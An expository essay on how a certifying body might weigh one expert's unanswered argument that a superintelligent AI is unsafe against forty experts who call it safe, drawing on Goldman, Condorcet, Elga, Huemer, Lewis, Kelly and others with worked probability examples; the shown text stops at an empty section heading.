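# Weighing a lone expert's strong argument against majority expert opinion

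## The problem of one strong argument against many experts

People who must act on a technical question usually rely on experts, who sometimes disagree. One awkward case is when nearly everyone in a field holds one view and a single expert rejects it with a seemingly strong argument that the others have not answered. The problem belongs to social epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies how people gain knowledge from one another.

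In a fictional case, a government has set up a certifying body to decide whether a company may release a superintelligent system, meaning an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The body consults 41 experts. Forty say the system is safe. The lone dissenter says it is not and gives a written argument, which nobody has answered. The body must approve or refuse the release, and until it decides, the delay is in effect a refusal.

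The case leaves open how the 40 reached their view. They may have examined the system separately, or they may all have read the same test report from the company that built it. Some may have studied the dissenter's argument and found it weak without writing down why, while others may never have read it. An argument can lack a successful reply because it is sound or because few people have tried to refute it, and outsiders may not be able to tell which. The body can err by certifying a system that does great harm, or by keeping a safe system out of use because of a mistaken objection and losing whatever medicine or science would have come from it.

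### Consensus as a condition for building superintelligence

Something close to this case is already part of a public demand. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The Institute reported more than 15,000 signatures on 22 October 2025, and the Statement's page later listed 71,390. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, said that this was not a ban or a moratorium in the usual sense, only a requirement for adequate safety measures. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports a poll by the Institute in which 64% of Americans wanted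 no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

The Statement has no rule for how dissent counts. Forty experts out of 41 is nearly 98%, which most people would call a broad consensus, and on that reading the scientific condition is met despite the dissent. But "scientific consensus" could also mean that a field has dealt with the serious objections, in which case one good unanswered argument shows that there is no consensus yet. The wording does settle who bears the burden of proof. The prohibition stands until there is consensus, so any doubt about whether consensus exists favours keeping it.

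By autumn 2026, legislators in two countries had proposed bans on superintelligence. In the United States, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill on 23 September, not yet numbered, that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. In the United Kingdom, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September, and more than 70 MPs and peers urged the prime minister to back it, but the government declined (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Private members' bills like Sobel's very rarely become law, according to *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons.

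Neither proposal makes its ban depend on scientific consensus. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* describes the American ban as permanent, and the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft of the British law by the campaign group ControlAI, contains no procedure for lifting the ban. Expert judgement would still matter under both. A board of AI experts would advise the American department, according to Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The British draft requires developers to take precautions against "material" improvements in certain dangerous skills, and an improvement is material if a person with relevant expertise would consider it meaningful. Neither the American summary nor the British draft specifies whose judgement counts if one expert would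 consider an improvement meaningful and 40 would not.

### The novice and the two experts

The general problem is much older than AI. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a man who is not a doctor can tell a real doctor from a fake one. The obvious test, checking whether the supposed doctor answers medical questions correctly, seems to require medical knowledge, and someone with that knowledge would hardly need the test.

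The philosopher John Hardwig set out the modern version of the problem in 1985 and 1991. He argued that a layperson who relies on an expert trusts blindly, because the layperson does not have the expert's reasons. (In the 1991 paper, Hardwig first calls this trust "at least partially blind" and then drops the qualifier.) He still held that people can gain knowledge by trusting experts in this way. But if the trust is really blind, it is hard to see how it could be rational to trust one expert more than another.

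That worry led Alvin Goldman, in *Experts* (2001), to formulate the novice/two-experts problem, now the standard statement of the issue. A novice must decide a question in a field without the knowledge to settle it directly, and two people who both claim expertise give incompatible answers. The problem is whether the novice can be justified in trusting one more than the other, and on what basis. Goldman assumes that limits of time, cost or ability prevent the novice from becoming an expert before the decision is due. A certifying body with a deadline is in much the same position.

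Some philosophers think that hearers have a right to believe what others tell them unless they have reason not to. Goldman mentions Tyler Burge and Richard Foley as defenders of versions of this view. The view does not help a novice choose between two experts who contradict each other. The novice may start with some right to believe each expert but cannot end with a right to believe both. Goldman thinks the choice has to rest on evidence about the speakers. Imagine someone resting in a parked car with closed eyes while a voice nearby describes the make and colour of each car that passes. Believing the voice seems reasonable. If the listener then looks up and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold, the listener no longer has that reason to believe the speaker, despite having learned nothing new about the cars.

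Evidence of this sort is what a juror uses when two eyewitnesses conflict. The juror did not see the crime, but can find out which witness was really there and which has good eyesight. Goldman asks whether there are similar checks for experts whose authority rests on knowledge rather than on having been present, and lists five sources of evidence, without claiming that the list is complete:

- the arguments each expert gives for their own view and against the rival's;
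- agreement, or how many other experts take each side;
- credentials, along with other experts' ratings of the two;
- the interests and biases that might distort each expert's opinion;
- each expert's track record on earlier questions.

Goldman thinks that a novice can sometimes learn from the way experts argue without fully following the arguments, and that track records, where they exist, are perhaps the best source of evidence. Overall, his view of the novice's prospects is mixed.

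The certifying body's case fits this scheme if the two experts are the dissenter and any one of the 40. The other 39 then count as agreement, the second item on the list. The majority has almost all the agreement, while the dissenter has an unanswered argument. Credentials, interests and track records could favour either side.

In what Goldman calls the strong sense, an expert has many true beliefs about the field's main questions and the skill to answer new ones. Someone who is mostly wrong about those questions is not an expert in this sense, however learned. In a weaker sense, an expert is anyone who thoroughly knows the evidence and what others in the field make of it. The body can at best establish that its 41 advisers are experts in the weaker sense. If it could tell which of them were experts in the strong sense on the safety of superintelligence, it would have little left to decide.

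### When the judge is also an expert

Experts can judge one another by starting from their own views on the subject. Goldman borrows an account of this process from the philosopher of science Philip Kitcher, who calls it calibration. In direct calibration, a scientist compares a colleague's claims with the scientist's own opinions on the same subject and gives the colleague more or less authority as a result. In indirect calibration, the scientist relies on the judgement of people the scientist has already calibrated directly. Novices can't start this way because, as Goldman defines them, they either have no opinions on the subject or lack the confidence to use their opinions to decide between experts.

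A certifying body may be a novice or an expert. A panel of ministers or judges would be a novice. An agency would be an expert judging other experts if it employed its own researchers, ran its own tests on the system and had views about which safety methods work. Such an agency could read the dissenter's argument and look for flaws. Many real bodies would be in between, able for instance to check the mathematics in an argument but not its assumptions about how training shapes an AI system's later behavior.

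Whether the body has its own expertise affects what it may reasonably do, and that expertise also has drawbacks. An agency that starts from its own opinions will tend to treat advisers who share them as authorities. If it learned its methods from the same textbooks and laboratories as the 40 experts, its agreement with them is weaker confirmation than it seems to the agency. A panel of novices at least knows that it needs a way to choose that doesn't rely on its own opinions.

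### How much an opinion is worth as evidence

The various sources are easier to compare with a common measure, and probability theory has one. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the number of times more probable that evidence is if a claim is true than if the claim is false. Goldman, who also calls it the likelihood quotient, treats an expert's opinion as evidence of this kind. The rule for using it is short:

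odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose an expert who leans towards reassurance says "safe" 80% of the time when a system is safe and 40% of the time when it is not. When this expert says "safe", the likelihood ratio is 80/40, or 2. If the body began with even odds, it should now put the odds at 2 to 1 that the system is safe, a probability of about 67%. An expert who always says "safe" has a likelihood ratio of 1, which leaves the odds unchanged, so the body can ignore that expert, whatever their qualifications.

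Now a second expert, with the same error rates, also says "safe". Multiplying by 2 again is correct only if the two opinions are conditionally independent, meaning that once the truth is fixed, learning one expert's opinion does not help to predict the other's. If they are not, the body has to work out how probable the second "safe" was given that the first expert had already said so. The table shows this calculation for three relations between the two experts.

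| Second expert | Chance of a second "safe" if the system is safe | Chance of a second "safe" if it is unsafe | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability that the system is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditionally independent of the first | 80% | 40% | 4 | 80% |
| Partly dependent on the first | 90% | 60% | 3 | 75% |
| Repeats whatever the first expert says | 100% | 100% | 2 | 67% |

In the bottom row, the second opinion adds nothing, even though the second expert is as reliable as the first. Goldman proves that this holds in general for followers who copy a leader.

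Goldman credits the philosopher Richard Jeffrey with pointing out that only conditional independence matters here. It is easy to confuse with ordinary independence. Two good experts will tend to agree because both respond to the facts. In the top row, the body would give the second expert a 60% chance of saying "safe" before hearing from either expert, and a 67% chance after hearing the first. This correlation is harmless because it comes entirely from the truth about the system. Agreement becomes a problem when it comes from something else, such as a shared teacher, a shared data set or a wish not to stand out.

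With 40 experts the gap becomes enormous. Suppose all 41 experts have the error rates above. Leaving the argument aside for now, the dissenter's verdict of "unsafe" has a probability of 60% if the system is unsafe and 20% if it is safe, so it counts by a factor of 3 against safety. If the 40 are conditionally independent, their joint likelihood ratio is 2 to the power of 40, about 1.1 trillion. The dissenter reduces the odds of safety from 1.1 trillion to 1 to roughly 370 billion to 1, a change too small to matter in practice. If the same 40 experts instead all repeat a single opinion, their joint ratio is 2, the odds of safety are 2 to 3, and the probability that the system is safe is 40%. Real experts will rarely be at either extreme, and the body will seldom know exactly where its own panel falls between them.

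The dissenter's argument is further evidence, but it is harder to put a number on. The body would have to estimate how likely it is that an argument this good, with no successful reply, would exist if the system were safe. A body that can follow the argument may be able to make a fair guess, but one that cannot has to guess from outward signs, such as who has read the argument and whether any of them tried to answer it.

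### What the certifying body can do

One approach is to count the experts and side with the majority. This is the easiest for the body, which needs only the verdicts and some reason to think that the experts are competent and not all repeating one another. Another is to check whether the argument's premises are true and support its conclusion, and to follow the result however many experts disagree. This is the hardest approach, and a body of novices may be unable to do it. The body can also judge the experts themselves by signs a layperson can check: their credentials, what they stand to gain, how they respond to objections and how often they have been right before. Most real decisions would mix these approaches, but the body would still have to decide which should prevail when the count favours the 40 and the lone expert's argument is good, as far as anyone on the body can tell.

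## The case for siding with the majority

If experts are right more often than not and make their mistakes independently, the majority of a large group is much more likely to be right than any one member. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, proved a theorem to this effect in 1785.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The theorem is about a group that chooses between two answers by majority vote, where one answer is correct. In the modern version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* gives, it has two assumptions:

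- competence: every member has the same probability of being right, and that probability is above one half;
- independence: whether some members are right makes no difference to the probability that others are.

If both conditions hold, the probability that the majority is right increases as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

Under these assumptions, the votes behave like tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. If the coin lands on the right answer 60% of the time, three tosses can easily give a wrong majority. In 10,000 tosses, though, the law of large numbers makes it almost certain that the share of right answers will be close to 60%, and so above half, which is why very large groups hardly ever go wrong.

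If experts judge independently and each is right more than half the time, adding two more makes the majority more likely to be right, because the newcomers are more likely to correct a wrong verdict than to overturn a right one. For example, suppose two experts join a third, and each is right 60% of the time. The newcomers correct a wrong verdict if the first expert is wrong and both of them are right, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 14.4%. They overturn a right verdict if the first expert is right and both of them are wrong, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 9.6%. A majority of three is therefore right 64.8% of the time. In a larger group, two newcomers can change the result only when the existing vote has a margin of one, and they are again 1.5 times as likely to correct a wrong verdict as to overturn a right one.

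The table shows how often the majority is right for three levels of competence.

| Size of group | Each member right 51% of the time | Each member right 60% of the time | Each member right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 60% | 80% |
| 11 | 53% | 75% | 99% |
| 41 | 55% | 90% | over 99.99% |
| 101 | 58% | 98% | over 99.99% |

The majority of a 41-member panel is much more reliable than a single expert if the members are moderately competent, but only slightly more reliable if they are barely better than a coin toss. If each expert is right less than half the time, the majority is less reliable than one expert. When each is right 40% of the time, for example, the majority is right about 10% of the time.

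### Forty votes against one

Suppose that each of the 41 experts is right 60% of the time, whether the system is safe or not, and that their opinions are conditionally independent. Each "safe" verdict then multiplies the odds that the system is safe by 60/40, or 1.5, and the dissenter's "unsafe" divides them by 1.5. The dissenter cancels one of the 40 "safe" verdicts, which leaves 39. Starting from even odds, the odds that the system is safe become 1.5 to the power of 39, or about 7 million to one.

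This is far more certainty than the 90% in the table, which is an average over all the ways a panel of 41 might split, including close votes. Once the votes are in, only the margin matters. A split of 21 to 20 would give odds of 1.5 to 1, the same as the body would get from a single expert.

To offset a margin of 39 and bring the odds back to even, an unanswered argument as good as the dissenter's would have to be about 7 million times more likely if the system were unsafe than if it were safe. Clever people produce convincing arguments for false conclusions much too often for that. If a mistaken argument of this quality would go unanswered for even one safe system in a thousand, its likelihood ratio can't be above 1,000, and the odds of safety stay above 7,000 to 1. The body can reach this conclusion without finding a flaw in the argument.

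### Disagreement between equals

There is also a philosophical case for giving weight to other people's opinions, even when only two people disagree. In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2006), Adam Elga asks how you should respond to disagreement with an epistemic peer, by which he means someone you expect to be right as often as you are when the two of you disagree. On his equal-weight view, if a peer reaches the opposite conclusion, you should think it equally likely that either of you is right.

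In Elga's main argument, two friends who consider each other equally good judges watch the finish of a horse race. One becomes confident that Horse A won, and the other becomes just as confident that Horse B did. If the first friend could reasonably be 70% sure of being right, the disagreement itself would be evidence that the first friend is the better judge. Over a long series of races, without ever learning the results, the first friend could become almost certain of having the better record just by assuming each time that the other had probably made the mistake. Elga argues that this is absurd even if the first friend really did judge the races better, because comparing the two sets of verdicts gives no evidence of that. He thinks the same reasoning applies when two people judge a claim on the same body of evidence.

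The full version of the view is more flexible than its name suggests. A person's confidence that they are right should match how likely they would have thought this, before working through the question, had they known the circumstances of the disagreement. If a friend can't think straight in hot weather and the day turns out hot, the friend's opinion counts for less. Elga also discusses David Christensen's example of two people who work out their shares of a modest restaurant bill and get $28 and $280. The first person may reasonably stick with $28, because before doing the sum they would have expected to be right whenever the other answer seemed insane. That justification fails if the other person finds $28 just as insane and past disputes of this kind have gone either way equally often.

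An agency with its own researchers could use the same exception if the verdict of the 40 seemed plainly absurd to it. But it would need some reason to trust such reactions, and the 40 might also find the dissenter's argument absurd.

Elga admits that the view is uncomfortable when there are many peers. Someone with 99 peers seems to have to give their own careful thinking only a hundredth of the weight, which makes forming an opinion rather like taking a poll. He says in a note that extending the view to many peers requires allowing for how independently they reached their conclusions, but he leaves that complication aside. On this view, if all 41 experts are peers, the dissenter too should conclude that the system is probably safe, however good the argument still looks.

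### Why a layperson might do better to defer

Most people on a certifying body would know less than the experts, and for them the case for deference is stronger. Michael Huemer, in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?* (2005), compares three ways in which an ordinary person can approach a public controversy:

- Credulity: find out what most experts believe and believe it;
- Skepticism: give up on finding the answer and suspend judgement;
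- Critical Thinking: weigh the evidence and arguments personally, and give no weight to the fact that an expert accepts a conclusion.

He judges them by how well they lead to true beliefs and avoid false ones. If one measuring device is right 80% of the time and another 60%, and you can use only one, you should use the better one. He argues that the same is true if the worse device is your own judgement.

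When experts agree, a layperson who thinks the question through anyway gains nothing by reaching the same conclusion. A layperson who disagrees with the experts is more likely to be wrong than they are, and one who remains undecided probably misses a true belief they could have accepted from the experts. When the experts are divided, Huemer recommends Skepticism, because a layperson probably can't settle a question that experts can't. How much agreement is enough depends on how much worse it is to believe something false than to miss something true, so a body that fears certifying a dangerous system might require even more agreement than 40 out of 41.

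Huemer also rejects the compromise of consulting the experts while giving some weight to one's own reading of the argument. A layperson's impression should count for less than a typical expert's, so with many experts it could hardly change the result. And since people tend to overrate their own impressions, forming one may do more harm than good. He compares the layperson to a patient with stomach pains, for whom it often makes sense to see a second doctor, but not to add their own diagnosis to the doctors'.

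Huemer grants some exceptions. People have to think for themselves about questions nobody discusses publicly, such as decisions in their own lives. Critical Thinking may also be best if something makes the experts less able than ordinary people to assess the arguments, or if the experts generally haven't tried. The possibility that experts are biased isn't enough, since ordinary people might be biased too. The last exception could matter to the certifying body, because if most of the 40 have never read the dissenter's argument, their verdicts don't yet reflect their superior ability to judge it.

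Ritola (2012) questions the contrast between trusting and thinking, arguing in *Critical Thinking is Epistemically Responsible* that reasonable trust in authorities already involves critical thinking. This seems right, since the certifying body must at least check that its advisers are experts, but it doesn't follow that the body should judge the lone expert's argument. Vaidya, in *Epistemic Responsibility and Critical Thinking*, objects that Huemer values critical thinking only for its reliability, and proposes that part of its value lies in forming a critical identity. That may be a good reason to teach critical thinking to students, but a certifying body mostly needs to get the answer right.

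### Epistemic modesty

Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) defends an even more general form of deference. He argues that in nearly all cases people should believe what an idealised consensus of experts would imply, and give their own opinion no more weight than that of any one equally qualified person. In *Should Agents Be Immodest?*, Daoust makes the weaker claim that modesty is permissible in some social settings, such as juries, where people of limited ability work together.

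In one argument, Lewis considers how a disagreement would look to an outsider. Adam thinks there is an 80% chance that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice thinks 40%. They are equally good at identifying trees and have heard all of each other's reasons. An outsider who knows nothing about trees would do best to settle on about 60%. Adam knows everything about the situation that the outsider knows, so he should do the same. His 80% already reflects his own reasons, so if he moved the average back towards 80% because of, say, the shape of the leaves, he would be counting that evidence twice.

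Averaging the guesses of a larger group reduces error further if people's errors are independent and don't lean in one direction. The average of 10 guesses then has about a third of the typical error of one guess, and the average of 100 has about a tenth.

Lewis also considers someone who seems to have found a decisive argument. A student in an introductory economics class learns the argument that a minimum wage must harm low-paid workers, because employers will dismiss anyone whose work is worth less to them than the minimum. Yet a poll of 38 economic experts in the United States found them fairly evenly divided on whether a minimum wage would hurt the employment of low-skilled workers. These economists all know this argument, and it is much more likely that they also know something the student doesn't.

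The dissenter's argument may be new to the other experts, in which case this reply doesn't apply directly. Lewis would then have people estimate what the experts will think once they have seen the argument, and the natural way to find out is to show it to them. If they change their minds, the argument was as strong as it looked. If they read it and mostly keep their views, its supporters should lower their opinion of it. On this approach, the lack of a written reply matters less than whether the 40 have read the argument and still say "safe".

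Lewis admits that experts are sometimes wrong and lone critics right, but thinks the opposite happens more often. His impression, which he doesn't back with a count, is that even people with a reputation for being right against the consensus fail more often than not, though they succeed more often than chance would predict. If he is right, a good dissenter is a reason to look into the question and be less confident in the consensus, but not to abandon it.

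Modesty has a drawback for the group, which Lewis acknowledges. If everyone deferred, nobody would discover anything, and people would count the same opinion several times. Suppose Beatrice moves from 40% to 60% out of respect for Adam, who stays at 80%, and a third person, Charlie, privately arrives at 40%. If Charlie averages the three figures, he gets 60%, but the average of their separate judgements is about 53%. Lewis proposes that people keep two estimates, one based on their own view of the evidence and one that also takes everyone else's views into account. They should usually report the first and act on the second. A certifying body could apply this by asking each of the 41 experts for an opinion before any of them hears what the others think. The dissenter could then keep defending the argument in public while privately accepting that the majority is probably right.

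### Habryka's objections

At a 2018 conference of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, Lewis and Oliver Habryka debated how well modesty works in practice. Habryka, who designs online discussion platforms, agreed with much of the theory but worried that people who apply it naively will make bad decisions.

One difficulty is deciding who the experts are. Most theologians believe in God and most philosophers don't, but philosophers of religion mostly do, at least in the United States. In a similar example from Lewis, set in the early 1940s, specialists in explosives would probably have said that no bomb could be vastly more powerful than existing ones, while physicists working on the atomic bomb would have said the opposite. Someone can therefore easily choose the answer by choosing which group to consult. For instance, a certifying body might get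 a different count from 41 engineers than from 41 researchers who study how AI systems fail.

Habryka also pointed to superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, who often do better than specialists. Lewis replied that this is a reason to defer to superforecasters, since most people are not superforecasters themselves.

They disagreed more sharply about how much a field's record matters. Lewis mentioned a man who claimed to have disproved the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets that mathematicians have shown the standard axioms cannot disprove. Both would dismiss the man without reading his notebook. Habryka contrasted him with someone who searches the internet for a while and disagrees with the CIA, concluding that Iraq has no nuclear or chemical weapons. He would give that person perhaps a 20% or 30% chance of being right, because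 he knew of no large group of experts who reliably got such questions right. Lewis thought a couple of hours of searching should count for almost nothing against the views of the many people who had studied the question for much longer.

Habryka's distinction matters for the certifying body because nobody has a record of correct verdicts on superintelligent systems. The 40 may have good records on weaker systems, but the experts disagree partly about how far those records carry over. This weakens the case for assuming the 40 are competent, but it gives the body no reason to think the dissenter's judgement is any better.

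Habryka also worried that people who form opinions by watching one another can set off an information cascade, as in a market panic, where few have looked at the facts. He thought people could do better than the average expert opinion by finding out how each expert reasons. Lewis agreed, but maintained that the average is usually much better than a person's own first impression.

### Modesty about modesty

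Arguments for deference face a problem when applied to themselves. Most philosophers who study critical thinking seem to favour critical thinking, so a layperson who followed Huemer's advice to defer to experts would have to reject that advice. Huemer replies that his paper is addressed to other philosophers, who must judge it on its merits before laypeople can defer to them. In *How to disagree about how to disagree* (2010), Elga concludes that views requiring people to move towards the other side in every disagreement fail, because they can give incoherent advice when people disagree about how to respond to disagreement. He keeps a version that makes an exception for that subject. Lewis makes much the same exception and admits that it is inelegant.

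This is probably acceptable to the certifying body, since it is asking whether a system is safe. But it should remember from Huemer's reply that deferring works only if the people at the end of the chain have looked at the evidence themselves.

### Can the body presume that experts are independent?

The odds of 7 million to one depend on conditional independence, which a novice can rarely prove. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that the novice may not need to prove it, because people should presume conditional independence unless they have evidence against it. He based this on a general principle about probability, that we may treat a factor as irrelevant until we learn that it matters. A body that knew nothing about how its 40 experts reached their views could then multiply their likelihood ratios, and anyone who suspected copying would have to produce evidence of it.

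Goldman replies that this is a poor default. Even if two experts in a field have never influenced each other directly, a third person or group has very often influenced both, and a novice can know this. Pollock's principle is for cases where we know nothing relevant, and here we know something. The choice of default also decides the case. If the 40 all repeat one opinion, the odds of safety are even instead of 7 million to one.

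Goldman criticises simply counting experts, but he thinks numbers can matter. He allows that a novice may reasonably expect some independence among scientists, who tend to criticise each other's work. If each expert is also at least slightly reliable, he thinks it might be right to side with the majority when it includes all or almost all of the other experts. He adds that experts are usually more evenly divided. The certifying body has one of the rare exceptions, so even Goldman's view gives it some reason to side with the 40.

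### A majority that is too large

The size of the majority is also a warning sign. If 41 independent experts are each right 60% of the time, the most likely result is about 25 correct votes and 16 wrong ones. The probability of at least 40 correct votes is about 2 in 100 million, and at least 40 wrong votes is far less likely. A body that sees a 40-to-1 split should doubt the assumptions behind the odds of 7 million to one before relying on them.

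The experts' competence could be much higher than 60%. The next table shows how high it would have to be for such a split to be unsurprising, still assuming that the experts judge independently.

| How often each expert is right | Probability of a split of 40 to 1 or wider for the truth |
|---|---|
| 60% | about 2 in 100 million |
| 80% | about 1 in 800 |
| 90% | about 7% |
| 96% | about 51% |

If the experts are right 96% of the time, the case for siding with the majority is even stronger than in the original calculation. But the body would need a reason to believe they are that accurate, and it has no past verdicts to check for a kind of system that nobody has released before.

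The other explanation is that the experts are not independent. The body can't determine from the count alone which explanation is correct, because 40 excellent independent judges and 40 readers of the same report would produce the same vote.

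## The case for judging the argument on its merits

A body that judges the argument on its merits doesn't need to know how independent the 40 experts are. If the premises are true and support the conclusion, the argument is good no matter who makes it or how many people reject it. A body that can check whether the premises are true and whether they support the conclusion might not need to count how many experts are on each side.

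### How an argument can screen off authority

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and the risks of AI, defended this idea in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007). He imagines a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks without giving reasons. A listener would sensibly believe the geologist and doubt the teenager. If both then give full technical arguments that are equally good, and the listener checks the references and finds them accurate, the geologist's fame should make little difference. But if one speaker has a good argument and the other a poor one, learning that they have the same qualifications doesn't make their claims any closer in credibility.

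Yudkowsky explains the asymmetry with a garden sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night. While it runs, the pavement is slippery 90% of the time. Someone who knows only that it is night should therefore put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. If they know the sprinkler is on, they should put it at 90% whether or not they also know it is night, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler. In probability theory, this is called the sprinkler "screening off" the night.

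Arguments can stand between truth and expert opinion in the same way. If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and experts who meet those arguments tend to accept the claim. An expert's opinion is evidence because it suggests that good arguments exist. A listener who already has the arguments doesn't need the hint:

P(claim is true | argument and expert's opinion) = P(claim is true | argument)

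For example, suppose the certifying body starts with even odds that the system is unsafe. An argument as good as the dissenter's exists 80% of the time if a system is unsafe and 20% of the time if it is safe. Experts call a system unsafe 90% of the time when such an argument exists and 10% of the time when it doesn't, and their verdicts depend on nothing else.

| What the body knows | Probability that the system is unsafe |
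|---|---|
| One expert says "unsafe" | 74% |
| A good argument exists | 80% |
| A good argument exists, and an expert who has read it says "unsafe" | 80% |
| A good argument exists, and an expert who has read it says "safe" | 80% |

Once the body has the argument, it can ignore the expert's opinion of it, because that opinion is based on nothing else. It could ignore the opinions of all 40 experts for the same reason if they were also based only on the argument.

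That condition is demanding, because the listener must have everything that links the expert's opinion to the truth and be able to judge it. Yudkowsky says that technical arguments are only impressive noises to a listener who can't follow them. He also grants that authority always carries some weight, since good experts are more likely to know about counterevidence, and the strength of a step in an argument may depend on intuitions that take 30 years to develop. He would therefore trust a statement about probability slightly more from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than from himself. But he thinks a stronger argument easily outweighs that advantage, and he mentions having found a small algebraic error in one of Jaynes's books.

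Hidden evidence can matter a lot, as a small change to the example shows. Suppose the expert has also seen test results that the body hasn't. Because of these results, the expert would reject the argument 10% of the time if the system is unsafe and 60% of the time if it is safe. After reading the argument, the body thinks there is an 80% chance that the system is unsafe. It should raise this to 90% if the expert accepts the argument and lower it to 40% if the expert rejects it. If the body obtains the test results and can interpret them, the expert's opinion again adds nothing.

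The certifying body has heard the lone expert's reasons but only the majority's conclusions, so it can't treat the 40 verdicts as screened off until it has heard the reasons for them. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, the economist Robin Hanson added that complete technical cases are rare even among specialists, and that a published argument is often a small part of what convinced its author. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought people usually trust authority too much when they can partly judge an argument themselves.

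### Kelly's total evidence view

People may disagree about how good an argument is even after they have all studied it. In *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2006), the philosopher Thomas Kelly argued that someone who has thoroughly examined the evidence need not become less confident just because an equally able person with the same evidence disagrees. He later weakened this position in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2011), where he defended the total evidence view, on which a person should take account of both the original evidence and the fact that others read it differently.

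Kelly's main target is the equal-weight view, which Elga defends. In one of Kelly's cases, two people with the same evidence give a hypothesis probabilities of 80% and 20%, and the evidence supports 20%. Under equal weight, both would move to 50%. Kelly finds it implausible that the one who reasoned well should have to move as far as the one who reasoned badly. The evidence itself would also no longer matter, because the two opinions alone would fix the result. If the evidence supported 30% and two people misread it as supporting 70% and 90%, they could settle on 80% and count as perfectly reasonable.

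Kelly thinks his view escapes Elga's argument about a long series of races, since it doesn't tell anyone to assume each time that the other person is probably wrong. What each person should believe depends on who handled the evidence better on that occasion. He agrees with Elga that after any single race both spectators should suspend judgement, because each one's evidence is how the finish looked to them, and their shared evidence is balanced once they tell each other what they saw.

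Kelly describes a mathematician whose situation is close to the dissenter's. Working alone, the mathematician proves a famous conjecture and correctly recognises that the proof is sound. Colleagues then examine it one by one, independently, and all of them declare it unsound. Kelly thinks the mathematician can't reasonably remain almost certain. The rejections are higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how reliable someone's reasoning is rather than about the question itself. In this case the evidence is misleading, but the mathematician can't be sure of that. Still, a real proof is extremely strong evidence, and one colleague's failure to appreciate it should not reduce the mathematician's confidence to what it was before the proof.

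Kelly says that as more peers independently give their opinions, those opinions count for more and the original evidence for less, until that evidence hardly matters. He accepts that if many reliable people independently made the same mistake, it would usually be reasonable for them to believe the mistaken conclusion. On his view, then, 40 independent experts who had studied the dissenter's argument and rejected it would be a serious problem for the dissenter, even if the argument were sound. He does not say exactly how far confidence should fall.

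But Kelly thinks real opinions are often much less independent than this. He quotes the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that people of his generation who studied at Oxford nearly all accepted a distinction between statements true by their meaning and statements true because of how the world is. Most of those who studied at Harvard, where the leading philosopher rejected the distinction, rejected it too. Kelly would discount opinions that students simply adopted from their teachers, because "numbers mean little in the absence of independence".

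Stewart Cohen calls Kelly's criticism of equal weight ingenious but, in *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View*, maintains that equal weight or something close to it must be correct. Kelly's advice is hard to apply in practice, because it depends on what the evidence supports, which is what the certifying body wants to find out. He also accepts that bad reasoning can feel the same as good reasoning to the person doing it. His view is more useful to an agency whose own researchers can keep working on the argument than to a panel of novices.

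### Experts as advisers

The philosophers Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski hold roughly the reverse of Yudkowsky's position. They think an authority's word replaces the listener's own reasons, which the listener still has but should no longer weigh. Raz argues from track records. If you know that someone is right more often than you are, but only give their view some extra weight while still making up your own mind, you will sometimes overrule them. In those cases you will make mistakes at your old rate, so you would do better to defer every time.

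Zagzebski supports this with experiments in which people and rats predicted whether a light would flash red or green. When it flashed green 75% of the time, the rats always chose green and were right 75% of the time. People chose green on about 75% of the trials, which makes them right only about 62.5% of the time if the flashes have no pattern.

Jennifer Lackey, in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, objects that a listener who may not weigh an authority's word against other reasons has no defence against absurd advice. Zagzebski considers a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life, and answers that a patient would trust their own belief about the pills more than the doctor's authority. Lackey points out that the patient would then be weighing the doctor's word against other evidence. She also thinks people could do better than Raz's policy by deferring except when they know the authority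 is wrong. This is true, but it helps only those who are seldom sure of something false. A more important gap in the account here is that a listener who may not weigh reasons has no way to choose between two authorities who contradict each other.

Lackey proposes that people treat experts as advisers. They would weigh an expert's opinion alongside other evidence, as a juror weighs testimony from expert witnesses on both sides. A good adviser also explains the reasons for an opinion. To show why the reasons matter, Lackey describes Matilda, a cancer specialist who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer only because a colleague mentioned it in passing. The colleague is right, and Matilda may well know that the diagnosis is correct. But she hasn't seen the test results and couldn't answer the patient's questions, so Lackey thinks she is in no position to assert it as an expert.

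Any of the 40 who have only read the company's summary are in much the same position as Matilda. The body could identify them by asking each of the 40 what they examined and which part of the dissenter's argument they think is wrong. The answer "I trust the people who tested it" would be honest and perhaps reasonable, but it would add little to what those people could say themselves.

Lackey is less convincing when she says that a listener who can't tell which expert is more reliable can at least tell who explains things clearly and listens well. People who are wrong can also explain clearly and listen well, even if those skills are a large part of the job for one of her examples, a hospital ethics consultant.

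### Proofs that a computer has checked

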